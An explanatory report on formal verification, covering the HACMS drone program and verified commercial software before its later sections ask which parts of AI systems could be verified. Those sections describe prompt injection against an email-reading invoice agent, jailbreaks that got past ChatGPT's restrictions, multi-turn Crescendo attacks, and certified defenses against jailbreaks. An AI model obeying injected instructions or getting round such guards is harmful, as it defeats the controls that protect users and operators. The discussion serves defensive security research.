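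The requirements also assumed that an authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a legitimate military operator might need to do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore do anything the operator can, within limits such as the geofence. Anderson's panel had worried about malicious users with legitimate accounts, but HACMS mostly left them out. This makes HACMS a weaker precedent for AI safeguards, because people who misuse a chatbot usually have valid accounts.

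Other exclusions were more conventional. The researchers did not try to prevent radio jamming, and they assumed that the encryption itself was sound. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels.

Some publicity went well beyond these results. AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot* quotes Kathleen Fisher, then the program manager, as saying only that the systems were "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks," which is more accurate than the headline's "hack-proof."

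### How much is an unbroken record worth?

DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system "to this day." In 2021, DARPA let attendees at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, try to break into the quadcopter, and they failed too.

Few people have tried to break in, however. The main evidence comes from one red team, which Cofer and colleagues describe as "friendly adversaries" who reported problems so that the developers could fix them. Conference attendees had limited time and less to gain than a hostile government would. The vehicles were research prototypes, so no enemy had much reason to spend years on them. If each of the four attempts (three assessments and the conference) had a 20 percent chance of success, all four would still fail about 41 percent of the time.

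The comparison with the first assessment is much stronger evidence. The red team quickly took over the original vehicles but failed against the rebuilt ones, despite having similar time and information and, in the later rounds, a foothold inside them. Its failures are therefore hard to explain by a lack of skill. The results support the claim that rebuilding the vehicles made them far harder to attack, but do not show how the vehicles would fare against a much better-funded attacker.

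Almost all the published accounts come from DARPA or from people it paid. The award reported in Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* also came from DARPA, which gave it to the program's own former managers. The quadcopter's code is public, so outsiders can check some of the claims, but an independent assessment of a fielded system would be more convincing.

### From demonstration to adoption

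Fisher and colleagues hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which military agencies would require proofs of correctness in their contracts, and companies would develop the skills to win those contracts, then use those skills in civilian products such as insulin pumps. In the third phase, HACMS researchers studied how to use their tools in ground robots, self-driving military trucks, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Every study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system.

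In April 2017, DARPA chose the Rockwell Collins team to apply the methods to more platforms (Daigle, 2017, *Rockwell Collins and HACMS team to secure DARPA platforms from cyberattacks*). Among the programs that followed, CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering) developed tools for designing systems to resist attack from the start. SafeDocs worked on verified parsers. Parsers read incoming files and messages, and attackers often exploit them. PROVERS, which also funds some of the recent seL4 proofs, is developing tools to help engineers without special training design software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes. In 2025, Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, completed another seL4 integration.

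Eight years after the Little Bird's flight, DARPA was still promoting adoption of its tools. Its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) claims that the tools can secure nearly all existing and future Defense Department systems, which is hard to reconcile with the limits that Klein and colleagues describe. DARPA has also started an accelerator program to "kickstart" widespread use, according to Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program*.

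### Why did a success need more public money?

HACMS produced prototypes and research tools that aren't ready for contractors to use on a deadline. DARPA concedes that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones, take longer to learn and require more initial investment. Experts are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 formal-methods specialists in the world.

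The skills problem may be smaller than it looks. Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird, and they benefited from seL4's proofs without having to prove anything about it themselves. But DARPA paid for the tools' inventors to help them, and a contractor without that help would have a harder time.

Contractors also had little reason to start, because the virtuous cycle depended on military buyers requiring proofs, and DARPA, a research agency, does not write the requirements for most weapons and vehicles. LOCK had faced a similar problem when NSA funded its development but not its evaluation. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs of correctness to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulators, insurers or the courts made them necessary. They added that society has rarely held software makers responsible for flaws in their code.

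Another possible explanation is that buyers considered the methods and found them poor value. Klein and colleagues say that engineers can now build some high-assurance systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. If that were generally true, contractors should have needed less persuading. The main accounts of HACMS give no separate cost for the Little Bird's retrofit, so an outside program manager would have had trouble checking the cost claim. Any savings might also go to the military rather than the contractor, since the contractor pays for the extra work during development and the military bears the consequences of a successful attack years later.

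The lack of a requirement is probably the most important of these causes. Products meeting the Orange Book's C2 class spread once agencies had to buy them. After HACMS, no one similarly required proofs, so DARPA had to keep lowering the cost of a technology that contractors did not have to use.

In 2025, the National Academies advised placing formal-methods engineers, paid for by DARPA, inside defense programs. This would recreate some of the conditions on the Little Bird, where people who knew the system worked alongside people who knew the tools. It would also spare program managers the cost of hiring scarce specialists for an uncertain benefit. But accepting a free engineer doesn't commit a program to paying for one later. Unless the armed services start to ask for evidence from formal methods in their contracts, the work could stop when DARPA's funding ends.

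## When have companies paid for high assurance themselves?

Some high-assurance products besides chips and smart cards have private buyers. Amazon and Microsoft have each put years of expert labor into formally verified software for their own cloud services, and Airbus has adopted a verified compiler that began as French public research. Premise 1 of the argument, that commercial buyers reward only product-grade security, is therefore too strong. However, these companies wanted more than security, and most of them built on research that others had funded.

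### Amazon's authorization engine

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, write policies that specify who may do what with their data. A policy might let a user read and write the photos in her own folder. When a request arrives, an authorization engine compares it with the relevant policies and allows it if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The engine protects more than 200 services and runs over a billion times a second.

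After about a decade of use, Amazon's authorization engine had become hard to change safely. Amazon relied on extensive tests, several rounds of code review, a central security team and outside penetration testers, but its engineers still struggled to be sure that a complex change would not disrupt any customer. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon replaced the engine over four years.

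1. They worked out what the old engine did from its code and documentation, and wrote this down as a formal specification. They then proved 52 statements about the specification, for example that a denial in any policy overrides every permission.
2. They wrote a new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the specification.
3. They built a tool to translate the Dafny code into readable Java, so that the engineers who ran the old engine could review the new one.
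4. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, or about twelve days of traffic at a billion a second.

The engine itself has 2,751 lines of Dafny, plus about 13,000 lines of specification, proof and descriptions of Java's libraries. That is roughly five supporting lines per line of code, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4. Dafny needs fewer because it passes most proof steps to an automatic solver.

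Amazon paid for all of this and got an engine that makes decisions three times as fast as the old one, though *An unexpected discovery*, a 2024 AWS post by Amazon's Byron Cook, put the improvement at only 50 percent. Even small savings are worth a lot at a billion calls a second. Cutting one microsecond of processor time from each call would free about 1,000 processor cores.

Rustan Leino created the Dafny language at Microsoft Research before moving to Amazon, so Amazon did not pay to create it. Amazon also followed the example of CompCert and Project Everest when it decided to start again in a language designed for proof.

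### A verified barrier between cloud customers

Amazon's next large proof addressed a problem closer to seL4's. Cloud companies run different customers' virtual machines on the same physical computer, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon moved the code that enforces this separation into a small component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor has to call this component to carry out any operation that touches a customer's data, much as programs have to go through Anderson's reference monitor.

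Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* reports that the model and proof run to 330,000 lines, and names seL4 as an inspiration. Columbia Engineering (2021) had announced a proof about another hypervisor, SeKVM, five years earlier, but Amazon appears to have been the first to put a verified hypervisor into a commercial cloud.

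According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proofs cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and they assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list managing attached devices among the functions Amazon has yet to verify. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

It is hard to tell how much customers would pay for the proof. The engine is always on in computers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which became generally available in June 2026, so customers who bought the new machines for their speed got the proof too. InfoQ (2026) reports that one customer, the database company ClickHouse, gained 36 percent in performance by switching to them without changing its code. Amazon evidently thought the proof was worth having, and Cook writes in his post that proofs make the cloud more attractive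 to "security-obsessed" customers.

### Project Everest

In 2016 Microsoft Research began funding Project Everest, an attempt to build verified replacements for the software that protects web traffic. Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues review the project a decade later in *Project Everest*. INRIA, the French public institute, and Carnegie Mellon University were partners, but Microsoft was the main backer at the start, and 21 of the 25 people who first expressed interest worked there.

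The team never finished its most ambitious proof, which was to cover how two computers set up a secure connection. Companies instead adopted individual components, mostly for cryptography and parsing. Mozilla's Firefox browser now uses about 17 of the cryptographic algorithms, and the Linux kernel and the Python programming language use others. Python switched to them after someone found a vulnerability in its existing code.

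A proof can make faster code acceptable, as with one of these algorithms, Curve25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. In 2017 researchers published a version that ran much faster by using new processor instructions. Mozilla and the developers of WireGuard, a program for private network connections, were interested until testing revealed several bugs. The Everest team then wrote and verified its own version using the same instructions, which was faster than any other known implementation when it was published.

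Because the code was open source, Mozilla and the others paid only for the engineering work to fit it into their products, not for the proofs. Their adoption therefore shows demand for verified code at a low price, but not that they would have funded its development.

The parsers are better evidence of willingness to pay, since Microsoft both funded and used them. A Microsoft security team studied past vulnerabilities to find the most exposed code. It started with the part of Microsoft's cloud that reads network messages for virtual machines, because an attacker can send anything to that code. The Everest team specified more than a hundred message formats in about 5,000 lines, and its tools turned these into about 30,000 lines of verified C. Product managers would accept at most a 2 percent loss in network throughput. The new parsers met this limit, and some ran faster than the code they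 replaced.

According to Ahman and colleagues, the parsers have run for five years without incident. This record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the red-team results from HACMS because outsiders don't know how hard attackers have tried to break the parsers.

### CompCert

Public research had a larger role in CompCert, the compiler whose verified parts showed no errors in random testing. INRIA released it in 2005. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) puts the effort at six person-years. The German company AbsInt now provides commercial support, and the National Academies name Airbus among the few companies that use it.

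CompCert probably appeals to aircraft makers as much for the speed of the code it produces as for safety. Compilers normally rearrange code to make it faster, but this makes the machine instructions harder to compare with the source, so makers of flight-control software have often turned these optimizations off. CompCert's optimizations are proven to preserve the program's meaning, so engineers can use them with more confidence. A verified compiler could add less to safety because aviation already had careful and expensive methods for catching coding errors.

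The table compares the five cases.

| Software | Who paid for the underlying research | Who paid for the product | What the buyer gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's authorization engine | Microsoft, for Dafny; public and private funders of earlier verified systems | Amazon | Faster decisions and safer changes |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Largely public funders, for the proof tool and for seL4 | Amazon | Stronger evidence of isolation and a selling point |
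| Everest's cryptography | Microsoft, INRIA and Carnegie Mellon | The same three; adopters paid for integration | Fast code with fewer risks |
| Everest's parsers | Mainly Microsoft | Microsoft | Protection for exposed code at little or no cost in speed |
| CompCert | The French state | AbsInt and its customers | Optimized code that engineers can trust |

### How engineers made the sale

For decades, advocates of formal methods told managers that proof was the best or only way to get enough assurance. According to the National Academies, this argument had little success in mainstream companies because nobody could quantify the extra assurance, while the extra cost was obvious. The teams at Amazon and Microsoft argued instead that proof would let their companies improve their software faster.

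The argument worked because these companies were already paying for long reviews and tests. A sensible manager would require them before any change to Amazon's authorization engine, for example. A proof can replace some of that work. If an engineer rewrites part of the engine to make it faster, the verifier checks that the new version still meets the specification. If the engineer adds a feature, the team can prove that existing policies will keep their meaning.

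Cook gives another example from S3, Amazon's storage service. Engineers had been updating its index about once a quarter because each change needed so much testing. After they wrote a formal specification and began using automated proof, they could release improvements every one or two months. AWS's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that verified cryptographic code made digital signatures up to 94 percent faster on an earlier Amazon processor. The code was too delicate for the company to rely on tests alone.

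Most of these accounts come from people who built the systems or advocate the methods, and failed projects are less likely to produce a paper. The benefits are still plausible because Amazon later funded a second, larger proof, which it probably would not have done if the first had gone badly.

The finding also explains why the same argument would not work for most software. A company that makes an ordinary phone app doesn't spend months reviewing each change, so a proof would save it little. It would have to recover the cost of the proof from customers, who usually aren't willing to pay much for security.

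### The cheaper route to better security

Most companies that wanted better security after 2000 did not use formal proof. In 2001 the Code Red worm used a flaw in Microsoft's web server to infect 300,000 machines in 14 hours. Another worm, Nimda, followed, and customers complained. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The Windows team stopped its normal work for two months to look for vulnerabilities, then spent about nine more months on the follow-up.

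In 2004 Microsoft turned this into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, and required it for most important products. Developers had to list the ways someone might attack their design, run tools that search code for common mistakes, and pass a final security review before release. Product teams did the work themselves, because separate security teams tended to find problems too late. Other large vendors soon adopted similar processes in response to commercial customers, since the US government did little to encourage secure development until 2020.

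Google had several versions of the code that controls access to its cloud services, and small differences between them could create vulnerabilities. Its security team wrote one carefully checked version, and Google gave developers a reason to use it. Teams that did got through security review quickly, while the rest faced extra reviews that could delay their launches and cost them their bonuses.

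Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out flaws like the one in fingerd, either by rejecting the program or by stopping it before any damage occurs. Google's Android engineers began writing new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. Over six years, memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of Android's vulnerabilities. The National Academies report that the number of memory flaws fell too, not just their share, as engineers fixed old ones and added few new ones.

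Rust, too, had benefits beyond security. Google found that its developers were up to twice as productive in Rust as in C or C++, and most became comfortable with the language within a few months. Few teams could adopt formal verification as easily, since most of the people who did that work had or were earning a doctorate in a related field.

Private demand therefore paid for a large improvement in ordinary software, but mostly within the product-grade tier. Microsoft and its competitors still release security patches regularly, and an authorization engine written in Rust could still grant access to the wrong person. The cheaper route also weakens the case for proof, because a buyer who can remove most flaws at low cost has less reason to pay experts to remove the rest.

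### What AI does to the price of proof

AI systems may be well suited to writing proofs about software because a computer checks the result. A buyer doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, and a failed attempt wastes only the resources spent on it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs that settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Those results show that long formal arguments no longer require years of expert labor, though the proofs were not about working software.

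How much AI would save a company depends on which tasks take the most labor. Amazon's team spent about a third of its effort on the specification, code and proofs, a third on translating the code into Java, and a third on testing and validation. Even if AI had done the first third for free, the project would still have cost two-thirds as much, unless AI also sped up the other parts. On seL4, where the proof took most of the effort, the saving could be much greater.

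AI could also help maintain verified software. Even a trivial change, such as renaming a variable, can make an automatic solver fail on a proof it previously completed. Everest's engineers spent considerable effort on such failures. At one point they fell so far behind the latest version of their own proof language that updating the cryptographic library took nearly a year. An AI system can try many repairs and use the proof checker to find out immediately whether each one works. This would be valuable to projects like seL4, which have struggled to fund maintenance and support for new processors.

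Ahman and colleagues expect AI to reduce both the cost of proofs and the expertise they require. Cheaper proofs would also make reliable proof checkers more important. The Everest team has found 26 bugs in its proof language that could have let it accept a false statement. Most arose only in strange programs that people rarely write, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might run into such bugs more often. Buyers would then have more reason to insist on small, well-tested checkers.

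### Why the specification is still a bottleneck

Unlike most famous mathematical problems, software rarely comes with a short specification that everyone accepts. Suppose a customer asks an AI system for an authorization engine and a proof that a denial always overrides a permission. An engine that refuses every request would satisfy this. The customer could rule that engine out by also requiring that any request be allowed if some policy permits it and none forbids it. But the customer would still have to define when a policy applies to a request, including how to treat wildcards in file names and requests with missing information.

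The proof will not catch a mistake in these definitions. Amazon had to compare the two engines on real requests to discover that its specification had missed some of the old engine's subtleties. Everest's engineers had a similar problem with Windows, where the only definition of some message formats was whatever the existing code accepted. They called the work of recovering these formats "specification archaeology."

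AI can do some of this work. Ahman and colleagues describe agents that draft descriptions of message formats, then revise them using automatically generated tests. But comparing a draft with existing software shows only whether it matches the old behavior, and somebody still has to decide whether that behavior was right. For a new system, there may be no existing software to compare the draft with.

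As proofs get cheaper, writing the specification will probably make up a larger share of the remaining cost. It is already much of the formal work on the Nitro Isolation Engine. Engineers had to describe the processor, the hypervisor's operations and what isolation means before they could prove that the code enforced it.

### What private demand required, and what public research supplied

According to the National Academies, the software that companies and public bodies have verified is critical to security or safety, heavily used and usually fairly small. Heavy use spreads the cost of the proof, as it does for smart cards. Amazon and Microsoft also had a financial reason to verify their software because they own and run it. They keep the savings from faster code and quicker updates, and they would lose customers if an attacker got through. The contractors whom DARPA hoped would adopt the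 HACMS tools lacked these incentives.

These buyers also had access to experts and were willing to wait. Amazon worked on its new engine for four years before deploying it, and Microsoft initially offered to support Everest for three to five years. Few companies have the experts and time for such work, and fewer would commit them to a component that earns no direct revenue.

It is harder to tell whether they could have done it without public research. The Nitro proof relies on Isabelle/HOL, which was developed at universities in Cambridge and Munich. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is working on Amazon's proof, and Chong and colleagues say the proof builds on decades of academic research. CompCert and seL4 had shown by 2009 that engineers could verify realistic compilers and kernels. Amazon founded its group for automated proof in 2015, and Everest started a year later, so both companies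 made their largest commitments after public funders had taken much of the early risk.

However, private laboratories also developed tools themselves. Microsoft Research developed Dafny, as well as the proof language used in Everest and the solver that both languages use. Mozilla developed Rust. Verified cloud software might still have appeared without CompCert and seL4, though probably later.

Government purchases also helped. The state was an early customer for SPARK, a programming language that private buyers took up once it had become practical. Researchers at the University of Southampton designed it so that engineers could prove properties of their programs. During the 1990s its main uses included government projects that required the highest assurance, although its tools could take hours or days to check a single piece of a program. By 2011, when engineers finished a 250,000-line system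 for British air traffic controllers, the tools could prove more than 150,000 separate conditions in about three hours. The chip maker NVIDIA now uses SPARK for some of the software built into its processors.

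## Which parts of an AI system could be verified as seL4 was?

A chatbot or AI agent consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a set of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by training on data. The surrounding software stores the weights, passes users' requests to the model, controls which files and tools the model can use, and keeps records. Engineers could verify much of this software with the methods that worked for seL4, because they can state exactly what it has to do. Nobody yet knows how to use those methods to verify that a model will refuse dangerous requests.

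### The software around the model

The table gives a possible requirement for each of four parts, along with the closest existing proof.

| Part | Possible requirement | Closest existing proof |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | Only approved programs can read the weights | seL4's confidentiality proof |
| Sandbox for code that the model writes | The code cannot read or change anything outside the sandbox | seL4 and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine |
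| Permissions | The model can use a tool only if some policy permits it and none forbids it | Amazon's authorization engine |
| Logging | No program can alter or delete an earlier record | seL4's integrity proof |

None of these requirements depends on what the model writes, so they would hold even if an attacker fully controlled the model, just as the isolation on the Little Bird held when the red team controlled the camera software.

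The hardware is harder to verify. Large models run on accelerators, specialized chips that do most of the arithmetic and exchange data with the rest of the computer. seL4's proofs do not cover the hardware that controls which memory an accelerator can access. The drivers and numerical libraries that run a model are also far too large to verify at seL4's cost per line, so engineers would have to keep them outside the trusted computing base.

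### Security levels defined by the attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the most detailed public guidance on protecting weights. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, but a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and, with help from experts it interviewed, defined five security levels according to the attacker each should stop, much like the AVA_VAN scale in the Common Criteria.

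| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Outside security reviews, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
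| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

A limit on data flow is a good example of a property that engineers could verify. Suppose a simple device lets at most 10 kilobytes per second leave the machines that hold a one-terabyte model. Copying the weights would take more than three years, however the attacker got in. But that rate would support only about fifty conversations at once, if each produces 200 characters a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would work without harming legitimate use.

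The experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore based on expert judgment, and no published test comparable to the HACMS assessments supports them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

RAND's study covers theft but not misuse by people with legitimate access to a model. Even for theft, the approach works best when the secret is a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the techniques behind AI models. A verified kernel would not stop an employee from giving away some of these techniques in a short conversation.

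### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, wants to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Their design puts the weights in enclaves within a network that has no outside connections. Only a minimal set of tested and cryptographically signed programs can run there. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and experiments that the model designs must run in separate, confined environments. As with Anderson's reference monitor, the aim is to keep the amount of code near the weights small enough for people to examine thoroughly.

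Current accelerators do not fully support this design. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected part of the computer's main processor, not on the accelerator. Current chips also lack a defense against "composition attacks," which combine several individually authorized operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest letting accelerators run only programs that engineers have verified do not leak data, alone or in combination. This project would suit a funder of formal verification because the requirement is precise and existing products do not meet it.

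Even this design relies on judgments about content. Training data, documents and code must enter the network from outside, and attackers could write this material to manipulate the models that read it. The draft requires automated screening and human review of suspicious material, but it describes the best available detection methods as inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Engineers could prove that nothing enters without screening, but not that the screening catches every attack.

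The standard is also mainly for companies that use powerful models internally to automate AI research. RAND had concluded that serving a model to customers at SL5 would need more research and development.

### Confining an agent that attackers can fool

An AI agent that reads email may encounter instructions from an attacker, such as a hidden line telling it to send money, which security researchers call prompt injection. Developers can train the model to ignore such instructions, and they can also assume the training will sometimes fail and limit what the agent can do.

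Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent can read email and propose payments, but only a separate payment program has access to the bank. That program pays only suppliers on an approved list, up to a monthly limit for each. If an email tricks the agent into proposing a payment to a criminal, the payment program will reject it. To prove this, engineers would have to verify the payment program and its isolation from the agent, but they would not have to prove anything about the model.

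This is architecture-level enforcement, the approach that protected the HACMS vehicles. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, which applies the same general approach to prompt injection. Even with such enforcement, an attacker in the invoice example could persuade the agent to pay a genuine supplier too early or to summarize a contract misleadingly.

The approach helps even less when the user is the attacker. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a poison, the harm lies in the answer, which the chatbot is supposed to send to the user. Engineers cannot close the channel that carries answers without switching off the product.

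Bloomfield and Rushby recommend strongly assured guards when checking a result is simpler than producing it. A guard for a nuclear reactor doesn't need a detailed model of the core, because a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow define a safe region. The payment program also has simple things to check. No similar measurement shows whether a paragraph about chemistry could help a poisoner. The guard for a chatbot is usually another learned model. Developers can have red teams attack it, but they cannot verify its judgment the way the seL4 team verified a kernel.

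Engineers can combine several filters that catch dangerous answers, but the benefit is hard to quantify. If two filters each miss 1 percent of dangerous answers and their failures are independent, together they miss 1 in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same answers, together they may still miss almost 1 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence. The assumption is even less plausible with attackers, because they look for requests that get past every filter.

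### Why "dangerous" has no exact definition

A proof about refusal would need a specification of what to refuse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, including who receives it and what they do next. For example, one user might want a list of cleaning products that produce toxic gas when mixed to keep their family safe, while another might use it to poison someone. Both might type the same question, so no rule based only on the text could distinguish them.

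Developers could instead require the model not to give advice it believes is harmful. But then they would need a reliable way to find out what the model believes. They would also have to settle borderline cases, because people disagree about what counts as harm.

Another option is to choose something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure. The theoretical analysis in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model as safe if it does not output the word "sure," which often begins a compliant answer. This specification is exact enough for mathematics, but a model could meet it by giving dangerous instructions without the word, and violate it by writing "Sure, I can explain why I won't help." Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies tend to fail when a system optimizes for them. An attacker searching for loopholes creates much the same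 problem.

Some narrower rules can be defined exactly. For example, developers could verify that a program blocks every message containing a string from a fixed list. That might help stop a known password from leaking, but an attacker could easily rephrase a dangerous question to avoid the listed strings.

### Why a proof cannot follow the model's code

Engineers would have trouble verifying a model even with a perfect specification. The seL4 team could connect each rule in the specification with specific lines of C. But a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from billions of weights acting together, so engineers can't connect a rule about refusals with specific lines of code.

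The program that runs the model is ordinary code, so engineers could in principle prove that it performs the right arithmetic. The proof would cover only whether the program runs the model correctly, and a correctly run model can still give dangerous instructions.

Checking every possible input to a model is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs. A verifier that can only observe the model's answers must, in the worst case, check every input, because the model might fail on any input left unchecked.

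A verifier could also examine the network's internals and try to limit how much a small change in input can change the output. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, limiting the whole network this way makes the model less capable, and the resulting guarantees are still too weak to justify that loss.

### What a robustness proof gives

Researchers have had more success with a narrower question, whether small changes to a particular input can change the output. The standard example is an image classifier, a program that identifies what a picture shows. Attackers can often make it mislabel an object by changing the pixels too slightly for people to notice. By 2019, methods that analyze a network exactly had not scaled beyond moderate sizes. That year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter) proved a guarantee that works for classifiers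 of any size.

Their method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If one answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the original picture cannot overturn the result. The guarantee covers every change smaller than the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the amount of noise, and pA and pB are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two positions are about 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

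The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced these probabilities. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance *d*, that classifier still gives the original answer with probability Φ(2.33 − *d*/0.5), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. This is about 91 percent for *d* = 0.5, 63 percent for *d* = 1 and 50 percent at the radius, beyond which the other answer could win. Cohen and colleagues proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

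Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 lets an attacker change 1,000 values by about 9 of the usual 255 brightness steps. An attacker who changes all of the roughly 150,000 values in a 224-by-224 color picture can change each by less than one step.

Obtaining the guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified about 67 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, and for 49 percent its answer was provably correct under any change within the radius. For the best classifier at a radius of 3, these figures were 44 and 12 percent. The method estimates the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can set in advance.

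Such a certificate is a real proof about a learned system, but it establishes much less than the proof of seL4. It shows that the classifier gives the same answer for all pictures close to a given one, but not that the answer is correct. A picture outside that range needs another certificate, whereas seL4's proof covers every input that a program can send to the kernel.

### Rewording a request

Small distances make sense for images because an attacker usually wants the picture to look unchanged. A person trying to misuse a chatbot cares only whether the answer is useful, not whether the request looks unchanged. "How do I pick a lock?" and "What would a locksmith do if I lost my key?" can lead to the same information, although they have few words in common. Adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning, although it adds only four characters, including the space. The number of changed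 characters is therefore a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

Most certificates for language models still count changed characters or tokens. SmoothLLM, the first formal defense of this kind against jailbreaks, randomly changes several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds, because the success rate of attacks declines gradually rather than suddenly dropping to zero. The paper instead offers a probabilistic guarantee based on measurements of known attacks, which is more realistic but applies only to attacks that resemble the measured ones.

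More recent methods preserve more of the model's usefulness. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack on the Llama-3 model from 84.2 to 1.2 percent. The model kept 94.1 percent of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 percent under defenses that alter characters. But the 1.2 percent is a test result. The proof covers only a limited number of changes to the input, so it does not apply when an attacker writes a new request from scratch.

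### Small proofs and long conversations

Certificates for single messages also weaken when developers combine them, if each certificate holds with a probability below 100 percent. In seL4, by contrast, each operation preserves the required properties with certainty, so a million operations preserve them too.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that is guaranteed to stay safe with at least 95 percent probability on each turn of a conversation. Multiplying these probabilities gives the simplest guarantee for the whole conversation, which falls to 60 percent after 10 turns, 36 percent after 20 and 8 percent after 50. A developer who wanted a 90 percent guarantee this way would have to end the conversation after two turns.

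These figures are only lower bounds, so the true probability may be much higher. Liu and colleagues obtain better bounds by dividing conversations into clusters and analyzing movement within and between them separately. In one example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 12 to 24 percent. They also prove that without such structure, the simple calculation can be exactly right, so better mathematics alone cannot remove the problem.

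Their experiments allow an attacker to change only five characters. The formal guarantee does not cover attacks such as Crescendo, which gradually steers a conversation toward a forbidden subject. Crescendo has succeeded almost every time against some commercial models, in fewer than ten turns. When Liu and colleagues tried Crescendo-style attacks on six older models, the models stayed safe at a rate above the certified bound. This result is encouraging, but it comes from testing, and the bound might not hold against a better attack of the same kind.

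### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a more ambitious way to bring formal guarantees to AI. Their proposal underlies ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. They argue that testing cannot provide enough confidence for the most dangerous systems. For example, OpenAI and its testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its restrictions within a day of its release.

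A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. For a self-driving car, they might work as follows:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the car, other drivers, pedestrians and the weather behave, including what the engineers are unsure about.
- The *safety specification* defines acceptable outcomes, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic rules.
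- The *verifier* produces a proof that the car will meet the specification if the world model is right, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not.

The AI that drives the car can remain a black box, because the verifier checks its proposed actions. Monitors check for signs that the world model is wrong, and a simpler backup system can stop the car safely.

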